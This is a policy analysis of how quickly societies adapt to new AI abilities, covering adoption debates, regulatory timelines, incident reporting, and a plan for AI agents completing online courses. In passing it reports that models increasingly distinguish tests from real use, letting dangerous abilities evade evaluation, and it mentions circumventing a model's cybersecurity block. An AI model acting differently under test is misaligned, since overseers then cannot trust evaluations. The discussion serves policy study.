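After an ability becomes available, people and organisations may take years to use it for anything important. If so, overseers have more time than the buffer suggests. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread this way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, and emphasises the large gap between a capable model and a useful product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison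 of their view with faster forecasts, reports that they expect the process to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from high-stakes decisions about individuals. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators also slow such tools down, for example by requiring approval for medical devices. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so society has many chances to intervene.

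The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to transform the world much sooner, thinks this evidence describes the wrong people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, whatever the most cautious institutions do. Doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients while hospitals held meetings about sepsis software. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which it expects to adopt new models quickly.

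Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that people can use AI without depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

ChatGPT's history in education supports both sides on different points. Institutions were as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but their caution did not slow the students, who didn't need permission. The most useful question for a forecaster is therefore whether an institution has to approve something before the harm can happen. If a hospital needs 18 months to approve a diagnostic tool, its regulator has those 18 months on top of the buffer, provided that doctors don't use a chatbot on their phones in the meantime. When the harm comes from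 a hacker, there is no extra time because hackers don't need approval.

Slow adoption can also make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Such an organisation will be slow to put a risky AI system in charge of anything, but it will be equally slow to repair its software when AI makes an attack easier. Its slowness lengthens the response lag for outside threats without lengthening the notice period.

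### A forecast

The table forecasts what would follow if, by the end of 2028, an AI company announced another ability that at least one G7 government publicly treated as a serious security risk, as happened with Mythos. Times run from the announcement. The ranges are judgements based on the record, and the outcome should fall inside them four times in five. "Widely available" means that anyone can download or subscribe to a model that has the ability and no working block on its use.

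| Event | Central estimate | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official restriction or written advice from a G7 government | 5 weeks | 1–10 weeks | Britain's and America's responses to Mythos |
| Ability widely available | 8 months | 3–14 months | Anthropic's prediction; Epoch AI |
| Half of the large organisations at risk have their own written rule | 9 months | 5–15 months | The 500 universities |
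| Regulators can impose penalties under a new law | 42 months | 24–66 months | The EU's AI Act |

The first official advice would probably come before the ability spread, so its unprotected time would be zero. For the organisations' own rules, the unprotected time would average about three months, with a range from zero to eight. This is longer than the one month found by subtracting the central estimates, because the lag and the notice are close and uncertain. For a new law, the unprotected time would be about 34 months, with a range from 12 to 56. These combined figures assume that the two dates vary independently, which may be wrong, because a very fast spread would also alarm legislators.

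The estimate for new laws would look too long if regulators could impose penalties under Australia's planned AI safety law before June 2028, within two years of the Medicare breach. To test the estimate for organisations, a researcher could list the 100 largest banks and hospital groups in several countries before the next announcement, then check how many have a rule after five months and again after 15. That estimate would be too pessimistic if more than half had a rule at the first check, and too optimistic if fewer than half had one at the second.

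Mythos offers an early test of the buffer. If someone shows that users could easily get around Fable 5's block on cybersecurity requests, the ability was widely available after only two months, which is below the range. If no widely available model matches Mythos by June 2027, the buffer was longer than 14 months, and overseers had more time than forecast.

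## Choosing measures that shorten the delay

The best way to shorten a delay depends on which part of it is longest. An earlier warning would have saved the hypothetical university described above only five days. Faster action by officials would have done little to shorten the delay in Australia's Medicare breach, because OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. Existing legal powers and firm deadlines have the best record of getting institutions to act on time. There is much less evidence for forecasting, rehearsals and early access to models.

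### The adaptation cycle

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps: someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Companies and governments can intervene in the first two steps, for instance by releasing a model in stages. Adaptation is what society does to reduce the damage from an ability that has already spread.

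Adaptation can avoid harm, defend against it or remedy it. For example, police can avoid some cyberattacks on a power grid by making hackers fear prosecution. The power company can defend itself by fixing flaws in its software, so that an attack fails. If an attack succeeds, a hospital with a backup generator can remedy some of the damage by continuing to treat patients.

To adapt, a society has to keep repeating three steps. It identifies and assesses the risks, then does the same for possible responses, then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. The first step corresponds to noticing, the second to deciding, and the third to writing, putting into effect and checking.

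*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the same idea, cites road safety as a past success. Although the number of vehicles kept growing, road deaths began to fall around 1970, partly because of seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. This is good evidence that adaptation can work, but not that it can work quickly, because cars had been common for decades by then.

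### Hearing about an ability sooner

A deadline for reporting incidents is the easiest of these measures to quantify. The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data. If a similar deadline had applied to OpenAI once its staff had documented the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard about it at least 26 days sooner, cutting the total delay from 92 days to 66 or less. No reporting deadline could have removed the time before OpenAI found the breach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes incident reporting among its goals for companies and governments, but notes gaps in putting incident response into practice.

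The benefit of early government access to models is harder to estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos early, and British authorities issued guidance 38 days after the announcement, but nobody knows how long they would have taken without that access. Test results can also reassure officials too much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

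Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). These evaluators could learn of a model's abilities months before its launch, but that would help a regulator only if the evaluators were free to share what they learned.

Forecasting has the weakest record, since universities made almost no use of the 197 days between Sharples's warning and ChatGPT's release. Bernardi and colleagues describe a better example, in which two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected the spread of AI that finds software flaws and invested in protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks. The agencies had started by May 2024, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. It is unknown how much harm this has prevented.

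### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

Officials can spend less time deciding if they agree in advance which events will trigger which responses. Then they only have to confirm that an event has happened.

The best evidence comes from disaster relief. In July 2020, a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh triggered the release of United Nations money under a plan that agencies had already agreed on. Many households received cash before the water peaked, while they could still use it to prepare. But floods are an easier case than AI, because forecasters can measure a river and have many past floods to learn from.

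AI companies have begun making similar plans for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage risks from more capable models, but most such efforts are still voluntary. No public account of the Mythos or Medicare cases describes a government response that followed automatically from an agreed threshold, though such a response might have prevented the dispute over Fable 5.

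### Having the powers and the text ready

The evidence is strongest for giving officials legal powers before they need them. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in ten days and England's education secretary directed Ofqual in 13, both under existing laws, whereas the EU's new AI Act took 44 months to become enforceable. This comparison exaggerates the time saved, because an emergency order is much simpler than the AI Act. Still, both officials would probably have taken longer without existing powers.

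Some regulators lack the powers they need. In September 2025 the Australian Department of Education (2025) was consulting on stronger powers for TEQSA, the university regulator, so that it could take "timely and appropriate actions".

Regulators can also approve most of a response before they know the details. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, European regulators had approved "mock-up" vaccines made with a different strain. Manufacturers then swapped in the new strain, and regulators approved the first of these vaccines within four months of the pandemic's declaration. The speed had a drawback, since studies later linked one of the vaccines, Pandemrix, to narcolepsy in a small number of children and teenagers.

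The equivalent for a ministry is provisional guidance with a fixed review date. Japan issued provisional guidelines for schools but took nearly 18 months to replace them, and Australia finished a promised 12-month review of its framework after about 20 months. An expiry date would probably work better than a review date, because schools would lose the rule if officials did nothing. However, a useful rule could lapse because nobody renewed it.

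### Preparing the people who have to act

A regulator can get a whole sector to respond by setting a deadline, as TEQSA did when it demanded action plans on generative AI from Australian higher education providers. It sent the request on 3 June 2024 and wanted answers by 3 July. iTnews' *Australian higher education providers to be asked for GenAI action plans* puts the number of providers at 203, and TEQSA's *Gen AI strategies for Australian higher education* reports that all of them replied.

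The providers were slower than the 30-day deadline suggests. Future Campus' *TEQSA reminder on the need for AI answers* reports that they had known since the previous October that the request was coming, which gave them eight or nine months. On the earlier estimate, only about half of the top 500 universities would have written their own rule within nine months of ChatGPT's release. This comparison is too favourable to TEQSA, because ChatGPT was already more than ten months old when the regulator first wrote to providers, and a plan is easier to produce than a working rule.

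Staff also need time and help to carry out a plan. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began work in January 2026 and reported in August, heard that even small changes to curriculum requirements took a long time to approve. MIT (2026) recommends quicker routes for experiments, a person responsible for AI in each school, and a team to help instructors redesign courses, since existing support staff are at capacity. These ideas are sensible but too new to have results.

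Officials can find weaknesses in a rehearsal and then fail to fix them. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, they had not fixed many of the problems.

When ministers cancelled England's exams in 2020, Ofqual took 65 days to settle how it would calculate replacement grades. England has since created a reserve procedure in which schools collect evidence of students' work during the course, so that teachers could award grades if ministers cancelled exams again. Nobody has needed the procedure yet, but having it ready could plausibly save weeks.

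### Measuring practice routinely

Checking whether a rule worked takes longest when nobody has planned the check, because researchers then have to reconstruct what people did before the rule. A university could avoid this by repeating the University of Reading's blind test on its own markers every year. If the markers caught a smaller share of the AI-written work than before, the university would know within a year that its assessments needed to change.

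Broader measures are less useful for this purpose. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome a society wants, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and then identifying the capacities that should produce it. This could help a government find weak spots, but a country can have plenty of trained staff and still adopt a rule that fails. MIT's committee wants to track AI use, campus engagement and student satisfaction, none of which would show whether students did their own work.

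### A plan for AI agents in online courses

AI agents can now complete whole online courses, and education bodies had some warning of this too. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes opening the course platform Canvas with Perplexity's AI browser, which "jumped right into completing quizzes". In November 2025, CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* warned California's community colleges that agents could log in as a student, submit coursework and pass for an ordinary browser. By early March 2026, an entrepreneur had launched Einstein, an agent built for Canvas, according to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026).

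Suppose a ministry with authority over universities wants to be ready for the academic year that starts in September 2027. The dates and thresholds in this plan are invented.

| Part of the lag | Owner | Trigger | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Ministry's testing team | Every three months, or a major new agent | Run agents through ten real courses, using test accounts | 1 March 2027 |
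| Deciding | A named senior official | An agent passes at least three courses | Choose from a list of responses agreed in advance | 15 March |
| Writing | Ministry's lawyers and assessment staff | The official's decision | Issue a provisional rule that expires after a year | 14 April |
| Putting into effect | Each university's head of teaching | The provisional rule | Submit a plan with staff, rooms and dates | 14 May |
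| Putting into effect | Course leaders | The new academic year | Add a supervised assessment to each affected course | 1 September |
| Checking | National quality agency | The end of the first term | Repeat the test on the new courses and publish the results | 31 January 2028 |

The rule would come 44 days after the test results, and the first evidence of whether it worked would come 336 days after them. Today's AI agents would probably pass three courses in the first test, so the ministry should agree on its list of responses and confirm its legal powers before March.

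The list should cover all three kinds of adaptation. Universities could try to avoid the problem by banning agents from student accounts and asking course platforms to block them. This is the weakest option, because an agent that looks like an ordinary browser is hard to block. AI companies have also declined to make agents identify themselves inside course platforms, according to *Six Words and a Login*, rawveg's AI-assisted blog post summarising a New York Times investigation.

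Universities could defend against agents by making students pass a supervised exam or a conversation about their work. An agent could still do the coursework, but the student could no longer pass without knowing the subject. Universities could also remedy doubtful credits by asking the students who hold them to take a supervised test before graduating. They would need an appeals process, since an honest student might be ill on the day or have forgotten a course taken two years earlier.

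If 20,000 online students each had a 15-minute conversation with an examiner, the conversations would take 5,000 hours of staff time, or 50 hours each for a team of 100 examiners. The ministry should therefore rehearse with one course in June to find out how long a conversation takes before every university has to run them.

Students who live far from campus are harder to supervise. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* points out that the EU's AI Act treats systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk. MIT's committee found that current "lockdown" browsers, which block other software during an exam, are buggy and too much like surveillance. Booking rooms at local colleges would probably be safer, though less convenient for students who chose an online course because they could not travel.

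### What it costs to act early

Frequent testing makes false alarms likely. If a regulator runs a test every month and each one has a 5% chance of wrongly raising the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

If the regulator acts only when a second, independent test agrees, the figure falls to about 3%. In practice the two tests may share a flaw, which would make the improvement smaller. The second test also takes time. A reasonable compromise is to take easy, reversible steps after the first alarm, such as warning banks, and to wait for the second test to agree before ordering a company to withdraw a product.

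A false alarm can do harm when the response is drastic. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never became a pandemic, and stopped after reports linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis.

Early rules can also entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". JCQ's first guidance directed teachers to an AI detector that OpenAI withdrew within four months. The rule's expiry date in the online course plan limits the risk of entrenchment, but a university that has built new exam rooms will be reluctant to switch to another approach a year later.

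Supervised assessment also has drawbacks for learning. In *From Compass to Map*, Lodge (2025) warns that a return to exams may confirm that students have learned something without helping them retain it. MIT's committee adds that weighting exams more heavily gives students less reason to work through long, difficult problems during term.

Governments may also use emergency powers badly. According to Anthropic, the American order on Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified. A law could require every such order to have written reasons, an automatic end date and a fast appeal. The appeal would have to be much faster than in Italy, where a court took 16 months to annul OpenAI's fine.

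Delay also has a downside when the ability is useful. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist but also students and scientists working on disease.

### Whether slowing AI would be more dependable

Some people would rather give institutions more time than try to make them faster. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies had backed the call.

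By lengthening the notice period, a few companies can give every bank, hospital and school extra time at once. If organisations responded as fast as universities did to ChatGPT, extending the notice period from six months to nine would raise the share with a rule from about 32% to 50%. To get the same result by speeding up institutions, governments would have to cut thousands of separate delays by a third.

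The most obvious objection is that the companies may not slow down. Vonk notes that only one of Amodei's three steps, letting in outside evaluators, was a commitment, and the other two were requests to everyone else. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that slowing the most advanced models would protect the companies already in the lead. That is a good reason to distrust rules written by those companies, but a hospital would benefit from the extra time whatever their motives.

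A law could make the slowdown compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But new binding laws are the slowest kind of response in the record, so a speed limit might arrive years after the advances it was meant to slow.

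Slowing the leading developers also becomes less effective as AI gets cheaper and others catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A slowdown can therefore lengthen the adaptation buffer but not make it permanent.

Supporters of slowing down disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The time needed depends mainly on the danger. A year might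 be enough for banks to repair their software, but Lifland worries about keeping superintelligent AI under human control, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Slowing the release of a dangerous AI ability is probably the more dependable measure when institutions know how to reduce the danger and only a few companies have the ability. It does nothing about abilities that have already spread, such as agents' ability to take online courses. It also helps only institutions that use the time to prepare, which most universities did not do before ChatGPT.
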